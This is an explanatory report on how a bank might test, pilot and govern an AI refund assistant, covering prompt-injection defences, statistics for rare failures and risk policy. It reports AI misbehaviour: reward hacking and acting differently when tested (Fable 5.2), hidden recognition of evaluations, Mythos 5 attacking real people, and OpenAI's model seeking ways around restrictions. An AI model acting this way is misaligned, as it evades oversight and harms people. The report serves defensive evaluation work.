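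In the third use, the agent helped people apply for social assistance by guiding them through the form and asking about missing or inconsistent details. When testers gave it information the application didn't require, it entered some of that information in a significant number of cases and only occasionally asked for confirmation first. It also occasionally visited other, potentially malicious websites because it mistook text on a page for instructions. Its screenshots could capture any personal details on the screen.

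The refund assistant could similarly disclose too much, such as by mentioning a customer's salary when they asked only about one fee. A tool that gives it only the relevant transactions makes this less likely.

For the website checks and social assistance applications, the testers exposed agents to pages where an attacker could plausibly hide instructions, for example in advertisements. The partners concluded that indirect injection was the most prominent cybersecurity risk and warned that it could let an attacker run programs on the agent's computer. The agency's summary doesn't include an attack success rate, so the sandbox is better evidence about which risks to test than about how likely they are. Google also had a commercial interest in the outcome, although several of the published findings are unflattering.

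The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore recommends matching human oversight to risk. People may need to approve higher-risk actions in advance. Lower-risk actions can go ahead with a later review if someone can reverse them and those affected can seek redress. A wrongly paid $35 refund would be lower-risk. If the bank let the assistant change customers' phone numbers, those changes would be higher-risk, because someone who controls a customer's number may be able to take over the account.

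### When to limit the damage instead

Attack success rates help the bank choose between models and notice when a new version is easier to fool, but they are a poor reason to allow an action whose consequences the bank can't accept. Suppose the bank wanted at most a 1% chance that any of 1,000 attempts would expose a customer's record. Using the formula, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 attempts is excellent by recent standards, but it corresponds to about 1 in 740 per attempt if attempts are independent, which is more than 100 times too high. The bank would also need an enormous number of tests to demonstrate the lower rate.

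The bank should not rely on a measured rate of successful attacks when attackers can easily retry, when one successful attack works on many customers, or when nobody can undo the harm. In these cases, it should assume that an attack will succeed and decide what the attacker can achieve. To limit potential harm, Díaz and colleagues at Google similarly recommend combining fixed controls with defences based on the model's reasoning.

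The $50 cap is a fixed control, but it limits only the size of each refund. If a working phrase spread on social media and 5,000 customers used it once each, the bank could lose $250,000. Ordinary code could also require every refund to match a fee that the bank charged in the past 60 days and hasn't already refunded. Even an attacker with complete control of the model could then recover only fees that a customer had paid. The model could still be wrong about whether the customer deserved the money back.

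If the assistant issues 20,000 refunds a month averaging $30, it pays about $20,000 on an ordinary day. The bank could set a daily ceiling of $30,000 on automatic refunds and send further requests to staff. An attack on the refund tool could then cost at most $30,000 a day, whatever its success rate. A lower ceiling would reduce the possible loss, but honest customers would have to wait more often on busy days.

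Approvals are less dependable because people make mistakes. Search Engine Journal reports that Google, in its 2026 guidance on computer-use agents, recommends that developers ask the user to approve an action when the model's safety check calls for it. In RedTeamCUA, the 7.6% success rate against Operator assumed that the user stopped the attack whenever the agent asked for confirmation during the attacker's task or warned of an injection. When the researchers simulated a user who approved everything, the rate rose to 30.9%. With real supervision, the rate would probably fall between the two.

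Reviewing all 20,000 refunds at two minutes each would take the bank's staff about 670 hours a month, and they would probably start approving them without much thought. Requiring staff approval only for unusual requests makes more sense. Staff should see the fee and account history directly from the ledger, because an attacker who has misled the model can also influence its summary. The bank can measure their attention by occasionally adding a false request to the queue and recording whether anyone rejects it.

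Automated checks can also help. Google has added a separate model to its Chrome browser to check the actions that the main model proposes, because exposure to web pages makes the main model inherently vulnerable. Anthropic also uses two layers, one that inspects incoming data and one that can block dangerous actions. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and their failures were unrelated, the two together would miss 1%. But an attacker may find wording that fools both, so the bank has to test the layers together.

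Some designs prevent certain attacks altogether. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's FIDES, which tracks where information comes from so that ordinary rules can stop untrusted text from triggering protected actions. A strict version that required approval whenever the model had read a transfer description would be impractical for the refund assistant, which reads recent transactions in almost every refund conversation. The bank could instead have the account tool return only the date, amount and fee type. Strangers could then not reach the model through transfer descriptions, but staff would have to handle the few disputes that depend on a description.

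## What a clean pilot result does and does not show

Suppose the bank repairs the faults it found in the sandbox and starts a pilot. A hundred call-centre employees each use the refund assistant in 20 customer conversations and read its drafts before sending anything. Reviewers check all 2,000 drafts and find no costly wrong advice. This result falls well short of showing that the assistant meets limit B, which allows one such case in 10,000 conversations.

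### The rule of three

If the assistant fails in a share p of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)^n. The bank can work out how high p would have to be for a clean pilot to happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

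p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 2,000 conversations with no failures, the bound is 0.15%, which would mean 150 cases of costly wrong advice a month at full volume. Limit B allows ten. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but if it were 0.15%, one pilot of this size in 20 would still record no failures.

Bringing the upper bound on the failure rate down to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean conversations. At full scale the assistant would handle that many in nine days, but experts spending three minutes on each would need 1,500 hours to check them. If there is a single failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of conversations, and the bank needs about 47,000 conversations to reach the same target. Even an assistant that gives costly wrong advice at half the permitted rate, once in 20,000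 conversations, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 without giving any.

The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only 60% of costly mistakes, the 2,000 conversations count as only 1,200 and the bound rises to 0.25%. The bank can estimate the share that reviewers catch by planting errors among the drafts, as it did when it calibrated its LLM judge.

### Conversations that resemble each other

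Twenty conversations handled by one employee are less informative than 20 handled by different employees. The one employee may work mostly on mortgage questions, or summarise every customer's problem for the assistant in the same tidy way. If the assistant does well in the first few conversations, it will probably do well in the rest.

Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by a factor called the design effect:

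design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of conversations per employee, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations handled by the same employee. If r is 0, the conversations are independent and the factor is 1. If r is 1, all of an employee's conversations turn out the same way, so the pilot has only 100 independent results.

With 20 conversations each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 2,000 conversations then count as roughly 690, and the rule of three gives a bound of about 0.43%, or some 430 failures a month. Proving limit B with the same pattern of use would take 87,000 conversations. (The correction was designed for averages, so applying it to a result of zero is only an approximation.)

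A pilot provides much more evidence when the same number of conversations is spread over more people. If 1,000 employees handled two conversations each, the 2,000 conversations would count as about 1,800 independent ones. If 20 enthusiasts handled 100 each, the same total would count as about 180.

The bank can't estimate r for costly mistakes directly from a clean pilot, because the pilot contains none. It can estimate r from more common errors, such as missing deadlines, by checking whether they cluster under certain employees. It should also look for other kinds of clustering, such as by topic. If 600 of the conversations concern the same overdraft rule, they are good evidence that the assistant applies that rule correctly, but they show little about how it handles anything else.

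### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

A pilot that collects one answer per question cannot show how often the assistant would get that question wrong. Suppose a customer asks whether a loan payment can wait, and the assistant would answer wrongly once in 100 attempts. The pilot will almost certainly record a success, as it would for a question the assistant never gets wrong.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that hidden difference to predict failures at a scale nobody has tested. They start with a query's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate this by submitting the same query many times and counting how often the behaviour appears.

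Jones and colleagues next rank the queries by this probability and look at the highest values. These rise with the number of queries, because a larger set is more likely to include an unusually bad one. To project this rise, they convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall in a nearly straight line as the score increases. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

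As a simplified illustration with two points instead of ten, suppose the bank repeatedly asks the refund assistant 1,000 different questions and gets the first two rows of this table:

| Share of questions | Chance of a wrong answer that these questions reach or exceed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |

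Between the first two rows, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. On a straight line, it falls by another third with each further tenfold step, which gives the forecasts. In a month of 100,000 conversations, the bank should therefore expect at least one question that the assistant answers wrongly about one time in eight, though the forecast doesn't identify which question.

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true highest probability in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The longest forecasts covered about a thousandfold increase in queries.

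A factor of ten is a wide margin for a bank, since the 13% in the table might really be 1.3%. Some forecasts missed by much more, which raised the average error on a logarithmic scale to about a factor of 50 for the highest probability. For the chance that at least one query would go wrong, the average error was about a factor of 20 when the forecasts started from 1,000 queries.

The extrapolation can also fail. It assumes that future queries come from the same mix as the tested ones, so it doesn't allow for a new type of account or a change in the fee rules. It also doesn't cover attackers who adapt to what they see. Because the line is fitted to only ten values, one odd query can tilt it. The sample may also contain no example of the kind of question that causes the worst failures. Jones and colleagues acknowledge all of these limits.

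Their evidence is also limited because most of their experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence. This takes little compute with access to the model's token probabilities, but it leaves out every other way of writing the same thing. They tested a more realistic measure, based on repeated sampling, in a smaller experiment with 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce the behaviour more than half the time.

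Repeated sampling is also expensive. Measuring a probability of 0.1% takes several thousand attempts. At 4 cents per attempt, trying each of 1,000 questions 5,000 times would cost $200,000, excluding grading. Testers can cut this cost by dropping questions that are clearly not among the worst, as Jones and colleagues suggest.

### Newer methods for rare failures

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much testers can miss by checking only one answer per request. The study tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without any special tricks to get around the models' training. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer complied with 1.6% of the requests, but over 10,000 attempts at each request, the model complied at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.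 These percentages are for requests that the models should refuse and don't apply to questions about bank fees, but relying on one answer is a problem there too.

Rewording the requests mattered even more. Another AI model wrote 25 innocent paraphrases of each one. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of complying with one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for the worst paraphrase. A bank that repeats one wording of a question 10,000 times could therefore get a very precise estimate that is useless for customers who phrase it differently, so it should use some of its attempts to test paraphrases.

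Angell and colleagues avoid taking 10,000 samples every time by altering the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves often. They then discount each bad answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the altered model is 1,000 times more likely than the original to give a bad answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The technique needs access to the model's weights, the learned numbers inside it, so a bank that rents its model can't use this method. The same obstacle applies to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which proposes fine-tuning a model so that testers can forecast its worst cases from a small sample.

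*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works on rented models. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme answers, searches near them for worse ones and repeats. If a tenth of the prompts pass at each of four stages, each with a stricter threshold, the probability of passing all four is 1 in 10,000, yet each stage only has to find 1-in-10 events. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to measure how often models produced excessively long answers. But it builds its prompts mathematically from tokens, and the paper cautions that the resulting probabilities aren't estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The bank could use them to compare two models, but not to check limit B.

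Such comparisons are worth making because ordinary tests can miss large differences. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that the estimated failure rates of models with over 99.9% accuracy still differed by a factor of up to 2.4. If two assistants failed in 1 and 2.4 conversations per 10,000, their chances of completing 2,000 independent conversations without a failure would be 82% and 62%, so the bank would probably see two clean pilots.

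### Pilot users and everyone else

Even 30,000 clean conversations would show only how the assistant performs with the pilot's users under the pilot's conditions. Pilot users often volunteer, and they tend to receive more training and attention than later users will.

A pilot in Pennsylvania's state government illustrates the problem. Digital Service Network's *A Sandbox for GenAI in the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* describes how the state gave selected employees access to a commercial language model for a year from February 2024. For about the first six months, the participants came from a single agency and worked mainly in IT and human resources. Policy teams, lawyers and administrative staff joined in the second phase, which brought the total to 14 agencies. The organisers deliberately included newcomers and people with 30 years' service.

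They also gave participants a lot of help. The supplier trained them to write prompts, and staff could ask questions at office hours, in group chats or by direct email. A monthly seminar series covered broader topics such as federal AI policy. Researchers followed participants through diaries, interviews, focus groups and a survey every two weeks.

At the end, 85% of participants reported a positive experience, and many said that the model saved them time and improved their work. These are participants' opinions, and the Digital Service Network doesn't report how many people took part, whether they volunteered, how much time they saved or how often the model was wrong. A state that gave every employee the same tool with a link to a help page couldn't count on 85% of them liking it, let alone getting accurate answers.

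The pilot was more informative about obstacles. Some employees forgot to use the model because it wasn't part of their routine, and some had no time to explore it. Others struggled to phrase prompts or didn't trust how their data would be handled. These barriers explained adoption better than people's jobs or technical backgrounds did. If people struggled with prompts despite all that training, they will probably struggle more without it. Pennsylvania's methods suited its aim of learning how employees would use a language model, but they weren't designed to measure an error rate.

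If pilot staff choose when to use the refund assistant, its failure rate in the pilot can be much lower than after launch. Suppose it gives costly wrong advice in 1 in 10,000 conversations when the question is clear, and in 1 in 200 when the question is vague. If staff give it vague questions only 5% of the time, the failure rate in the pilot would be about 0.035%, which leaves an even chance that 2,000 independent conversations contain no failure. If half of all customers ask vague questions after launch, the rate would be about 0.26%, or 255 cases a month. That is well above the 150 that the rule of three appeared to allow, because the rule's bound applies only to the pilot's mix of questions.

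The bank can avoid much of this by choosing the employees and the conversations at random. It could also count vague questions separately and recalculate the overall rate using their share of ordinary traffic.

Staff behaviour also changes over time. In the first week, staff may read every draft carefully because the tool is new. After a few hundred good drafts, they may skim. Novelty can also make early results worse, since beginners ask clumsy questions that they later learn to avoid. Comparing the first and last weeks of the pilot would show whether results improve or worsen overall, if the pilot is long enough for habits to form. The bank could also withdraw the extra training and support for the last few weeks, so that part of the pilot resembles normal service.

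Close supervision can hide failures. If the bank had counted mistakes only in the replies that staff sent, and staff had corrected nine in ten costly errors, 1.5% of the drafts could have contained costly errors despite a clean result. At that rate, the assistant would make 1,500 costly errors a month if it later answered customers directly. This is why the reviewers in the example read the drafts.

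Most pilots include no attackers. The bank's employees have little reason to steal $50 from a system that logs their names, and fraudsters may not know the assistant exists. Evidence about attacks therefore has to come from the red team.

### When the model notices the test

The model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. This matters most in the sandbox, where the customers and ledger are fake, but it can also affect a pilot.

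Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which was which. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's range the newest model did best. Because the models were asked to make this distinction, the result doesn't show that they consider it unprompted or act on it.

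A model can recognize that it is being tested without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. Searching the logs for remarks about being tested will therefore miss most cases.

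The effect on behaviour is harder to determine, and models sometimes behave worse in tests than in production. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in production. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A model that misjudges a test's purpose may therefore fail even if it would behave acceptably in production.

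Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seems to have behaved better when told it was being tested, which is the more worrying direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment that tempted it to cheat on a task, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 rarely cheated in most of the other environments peralice built to tempt it, but it did cheat on an ordinary coding task with a flawed scoring system. peralice calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative. The results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's, since the added line also hinted at what the test was measuring.

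Developers' reports leave it uncertain how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. In Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. For three earlier models the share was 32–36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator had already declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model so often said it was being tested.

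If the bank's assistant recognised 80% of the 2,000 conversations as tests and behaved perfectly in those, only the other 400 would show how it normally behaves. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.75% on its normal failure rate. If it recognised all 2,000 as tests, the clean result would give no bound on that rate.

Nothing suggests that a customer-service assistant would often suspect a test in a real pilot, where the conversations come from real customers and contain few clues. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found signs of test recognition roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in production traffic. Test recognition is a bigger threat to evidence about the assistant's choices, such as whether it admits that a refund request failed or claims that it succeeded, than to evidence about its understanding. A model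 that misunderstands an overdraft rule will probably do so whether or not it suspects a test.

The bank can preserve the pilot's advantage by keeping the word "pilot" out of the system prompt and using ordinary customers' questions. It can also use a check from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in live traffic. A much higher rate in the evaluations suggests that they look artificial. Because models often don't mention a test even when they detect one, the bank should also rerun some sandbox cases with more realistic names and account histories to see whether the assistant's decisions change.

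Bad behaviour in a test still counts as evidence, even when the model says it thought nothing was real. In the July 2026 incident at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 targeted real people outside the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that such people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe the situation is simulated. If the refund assistant invents a confirmation number in the sandbox, the bank shouldn't dismiss it just because the customer was fictitious.

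### Finding failures and proving their absence

The bank's project manager might reply that this arithmetic misses the purpose of a pilot, which is to find failures while they are easy to fix, not to prove that there are none. The manager might add that a team that waits for 30,000 clean conversations before taking another step will never launch anything.

This is a good reply when failures are fairly common, easy to notice and possible to undo. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has an 86% chance of appearing in 2,000 independent ones. Most confusing replies and gaps in the fee policy will show up well before the pilot ends. If the bank then adds a modest number of customers, can still roll back, and could compensate everyone affected even at the upper bound, it doesn't need proof that the assistant meets limit B at full scale.

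A pilot can show that an assistant meets a less strict limit even when reviewers find some materially wrong answers. Suppose they found ten among the 2,000, a rate of 0.5%. If the answers were independent, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.85%, so the assistant would meet limit A's 1%. With the clustering from the earlier example, the bound would be about 1.2%, and the bank would need more conversations or more employees to show that the assistant meets the limit.

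The reply fails if the manager then cites the clean pilot as the reason to open the assistant to all customers, because that argument does depend on failures being rare, and the pilot was too small to show that. Its 2,000 conversations had only an 18% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 10,000. Limit C, on access to other customers' records, still depends on the permission checks.

Careful wording in the pilot report can prevent some of this confusion. Readers may take "No costly errors found" to mean that there are none. The bank could instead write that reviewers found no costly errors in 2,000 drafts handled by 100 trained employees, that this result is compatible with up to about 430 costly errors a month at full volume, and that nobody attacked the assistant during the pilot.

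## Turning findings into controls and risk policy

Once a test reveals a fault, the bank has to decide what to change and how widely. Repairing only the refund assistant could leave the same fault in other applications, while a new bank-wide rule could slow down projects that never had the fault. Someone also has to decide whether the bank can accept any risk that remains after the repair.

### Following one failure through the loop

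Take the double refund from the sandbox, where the assistant paid Omar Reyes twice because the first confirmation never arrived.

An engineer first reproduces the failure from the logs and finds that the assistant pays twice in 20 of 50 runs. Without this baseline, nobody could tell whether a fix had worked or the assistant had behaved differently by chance.

The bank then rates how serious the failure would be at full volume. With about 20 lost confirmations a month, the assistant would pay twice in about eight cases. At an average of $30 each, that comes to about $240 a month, which a bank can easily afford. The harm to customers may be more serious, because if the bank takes the extra money back after a customer has spent it, the customer could go overdrawn and have to pay another fee.

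To find the cause of a failed test, Badagi and colleagues advise asking where in the chain of components it failed, as well as what failed. Here the fault is in the refund tool. The logs show that it treats every request as new, so the ledger can't detect a repeat. The model isn't at fault for trying again, because that is the right response when a payment really has failed.

The bank changes the tool so that every refund carries the reference number of the fee it repays. If a second request arrives for the same fee, the ledger returns the result of the first. The number has to identify the fee, not the request, because each retry is a new request. This also lets a customer who paid two separate $35 fees get both back. A line in the system prompt telling the model never to retry a refund would be easier to add, but the model might not follow it, and if it did, customers whose refunds really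 had failed would get nothing. A fixed control in the software is more dependable, and IMDA sees model-based safeguards as most useful for risks that are hard to define by rules, such as harmful content.

Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, made a similar choice in one of IMDA's case studies. Its agent fills in security questionnaires, and early versions gave inaccurate answers when they drew on expired documents. The developers organised the documents by version and expiry date so that the agent received only current ones, and left the agent itself unchanged. According to the case study, the agent cut a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes, but no error rates are given from before and after the repair. The refund assistant would need the same kind of repair if it kept quoting last year's fee policy.

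To retest the repair, the engineer first replaces the model with a script that sends every refund request twice. The ledger should pay each refund only once. The engineer then tests the whole assistant with dropped confirmations. Fifty clean runs would be too few, because the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% on the rate of double refunds, or about 1.2 a month. With 300 clean runs, the bound falls to 1%, or about one double refund every five months. The engineer should also look for faults introduced by the repair. For example, the assistant might read the ledger's reply to a retry as a refusal and tell the customer that there will be no refund. The bank then adds these tests to its regression suite, the fixed set of cases it reruns after every change.

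The bank could still refund a fee twice, because staff can issue a refund from their own screen, which doesn't record the reference number, while the assistant is refunding the same fee. Suppose the bank expects this about twice a month. Rebuilding the staff screen would cost far more than the $60 at stake, so the bank adds a nightly search for duplicate refunds and asks the head of customer service to accept the remaining risk.

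The bank records all this in its risk register, a list of known risks with the controls, owner and status of each. The entry might change like this:

| | Before the repair | After the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The assistant refunds one fee twice | The assistant and an employee both refund one fee |
| Evidence | 20 double refunds in 50 runs with a lost confirmation | No double refunds in 300 such runs, and an estimate from staff records for the remaining route |
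| Expected at full volume | About 8 a month, costing $240 | About 2 a month, costing $60 |
| Controls | $50 limit on each refund | $50 limit, fee reference numbers, nightly search for duplicates |
| Decision | Reduce the risk, with automatic refunds switched off until then | Accept the remaining risk |
| Owner | Head of customer service | Head of customer service, who signed on 14 March |
| Next review | After the retest | In six months, or sooner if the tool changes or refunds exceed 30,000 a month |

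Finally, the bank checks whether other applications could fail for the same reason. If a second assistant paid suppliers' invoices through a tool built the same way, five double payments a month, averaging $4,000 each, would cost $20,000 a month. The bank therefore adopts a rule that any tool that moves money must detect repeated requests and pass the scripted test before an AI application can use it.

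The bank can only do this search if it knows what applications it has. The generative AI profile of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) recommends an inventory that includes each system's known issues and underlying models. The bank should also list the tools each application uses, since a shared tool was the problem here.

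### Local fixes, shared controls and risk appetite

The reference number in the refund tool fixes one application, while the rule for all payment tools is a shared control. Neither changes the bank's risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk it is willing to take to reach its goals, because the bank never wanted to pay customers twice. Raising the assistant's refund limit from $50 to $200 would change its risk appetite, as would requiring an employee's approval before any AI application pays out money.

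Confusing these changes can be harmful. If the bank responded to the double refund by banning automatic payments, it would lose a useful service because of a fault that an engineer could fix. If it relaxed a failure limit whenever an application exceeded it, the limits would soon have no effect.

In IMDA's example of how an organisation might divide these decisions, leaders such as board members and executives define the permitted uses of agents and the overall approach to risk. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, while cybersecurity teams set the minimum protections that every agent needs. For the bank, this suggests that the project team should choose how to repair the refund tool. The department that runs the payment systems should decide on the shared rule with security staff, because a change that suits the refund assistant might break another application. The board should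 decide whether to change the bank's risk appetite.

Shared controls work best when the cause of a problem is common to many applications. The California Department of General Services' sandbox rule covers every proof of concept. It is easy to check and protects against teams that underestimate their risks, but even harmless projects have to follow it.

### Why the project team should not accept its own risk

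The project team understands the refund assistant better than anyone else in the bank. It also has a launch date to meet, and customers and the complaints department will bear most of the consequences of any mistakes. The team may also have chosen the tests and argued over borderline results, so it's poorly placed to notice if it has been too generous. NIST recommends a similar separation in testing, with red-teaming and other structured feedback exercises run by people who aren't directly involved in developing the same model.

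The person who accepts a residual risk should have authority over its consequences. For example, the head of customer service can pay compensation, assign staff to the nightly duplicates or switch off automatic refunds. According to IMDA's case study, PwC Singapore divides responsibility in this way for an application that drafts internal reports. A use case owner is accountable for responsible use, a technology risk team advises on controls, and the developers build and monitor it. Specialists must approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

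Separate approval may only add delay if the senior manager doesn't understand the evidence and signs whatever the team recommends. The bank can reduce this problem by sending senior managers fewer decisions. It might let the team close reversible faults with an expected cost below $100 a month, provided the team records them. For larger risks, the manager should see some of the failed conversations and hear the case against launch from someone outside the team.

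Small risks also add up. Thirty accepted risks of $240 a month each would cost $7,200 a month, but no single approver might see that total. In *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft NIST guide to technology risk in general, Witte (2026) recommends using the risk registers of individual systems and departments as input to a risk profile of the whole enterprise. Senior leaders can then see the combined risk and decide whether it still fits their risk appetite.

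### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's own account, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), shows the loop working on a much harder problem. It concerns a general-purpose model designed to work unsupervised for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. The company gave the model to a limited number of internal users and monitored what it did.

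The model soon behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but led towards an outcome that nobody would have approved. Such sequences were hard to catch because OpenAI's controls mostly checked one action at a time.

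OpenAI paused access and turned the observed failures into new evaluations. It also looked for causes and found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better. A new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Users also got better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

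For the retest, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company then restored limited access and observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks before publication. It had deliberately made the monitor cautious at first and continued to adjust it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

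The case is good evidence that limited use can reveal failures that prior tests miss, since a company has little reason to invent such failures in its own product. It is much weaker evidence that the repairs were sufficient. OpenAI is describing its own case and doesn't report how many sessions, failures or false alarms there were. It acknowledges that a replay doesn't always lead the model to the same action, so some of the old failures might not have recurred even without the safeguards. One of the misses had no effect only because a command timed out. A bank should rate such a near-miss by what could have happened, since the next command might not time out.

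OpenAI also returned to limited access rather than wider use. The bank should do the same after a serious finding, because a retest built from old failures can't show whether the repaired application has new ones.

### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore published the first version of its governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. The digital ministry (MDDI)'s launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, calls the framework a living document, invites organisations to submit case studies, and says separate guidelines for testing agents are being prepared. The law firm Bird & Bird (2026) advised organisations at the time to compare their deployments with the framework and update their policies where they found gaps.

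IMDA released version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. The update added over ten case studies and advice on choosing controls, managing changes and noticing when human reviewers have stopped paying attention. Reviewers may have stopped paying attention if they rarely reject an agent's actions or respond very quickly.

IMDA asks organisations to test an AI agent's whole workflow as well as its final answer. Testers should check whether the agent completes the task, follows the organisation's procedures, requests approval when it should, and calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order. They should repeat the tests on varied data and include errors and unusual cases. IMDA also asks for a realistic test environment, as long as the agent doesn't get access to real systems too early.

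One case study describes a test that the bank could copy for limit C. The consultancy Knovel Engineering checked whether an agent at the property company City Developments revealed business data to employees who lacked permission to see it. Knovel used seven accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about areas that each account wasn't allowed to see. It then compared the replies with those that authorised accounts received.

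The new version also includes findings from Singapore's AI Agents Sandbox, where an agent entered unnecessary personal details in applications for social assistance. The testers read its recorded reasoning and found that it sometimes considered the details relevant or assumed it had to include everything it was given. IMDA suggests that more specific instructions could address this, but it warns elsewhere that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. Testers should therefore treat such an explanation as a theory and check whether the new instructions change the behaviour. *Singapore expands AI deployment efforts with OpenAI, NVIDIA, Google and industry partners* (2026) reports that the sandbox findings also went into a white paper for governments that want to use agents.

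IMDA suggests deploying an agent gradually by limiting its users, its tools or the systems it can reach. GovTech, the government's technology agency, limited all three when it introduced coding agents in October 2025. Only its own employees could use the agents, which worked only on lower-risk systems and could not connect to outside tools. During this phase, GovTech built central logging and a process for approving outside tools, then had a red team test the new protections. The second phase, which was just beginning in May 2026, will extend access to other agencies and later to contractors.

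GovTech loosened some controls because of its findings. Constant approval requests were tiring its developers, so it gave them the option of a sandbox in which agents could run some commands without asking for approval. It also simplified the process for connecting outside tools. Organisations can easily forget to loosen unnecessary controls, because these only waste people's time, whereas a missing control may cause an incident.

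IMDA expects every deployment to retain some risk and tells organisations to decide whether they can tolerate it. It sets no numerical limit and doesn't specify who must approve that decision. The case studies are useful for their designs, but participants contributed them and they contain few failure rates, so a bank can't use them to determine how much risk a given control removes.

### How the NIST profile compares

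NIST published its generative AI profile in July 2024, before agents were in wide use. The profile lists suggested actions for many kinds of generative AI, but contains much less than IMDA's guidance on limiting an agent's tools and permissions. It supplements NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* from January 2023, which NIST is now revising.

The profile is stronger on the decisions that follow a test. NIST recommends minimum performance thresholds for a "go" or "no-go" decision, a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risk, and regular review of the criteria for switching systems off. An organisation can respond to an important risk by mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. For the double refund, the bank could repair the tool, get its software supplier to cover the losses, remove automatic refunds or accept the $240 monthly cost. NIST advises against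 accepting a risk that exceeds the organisation's tolerance. For a risk within tolerance, it still recommends recording the trade-offs and measurements behind the decision.

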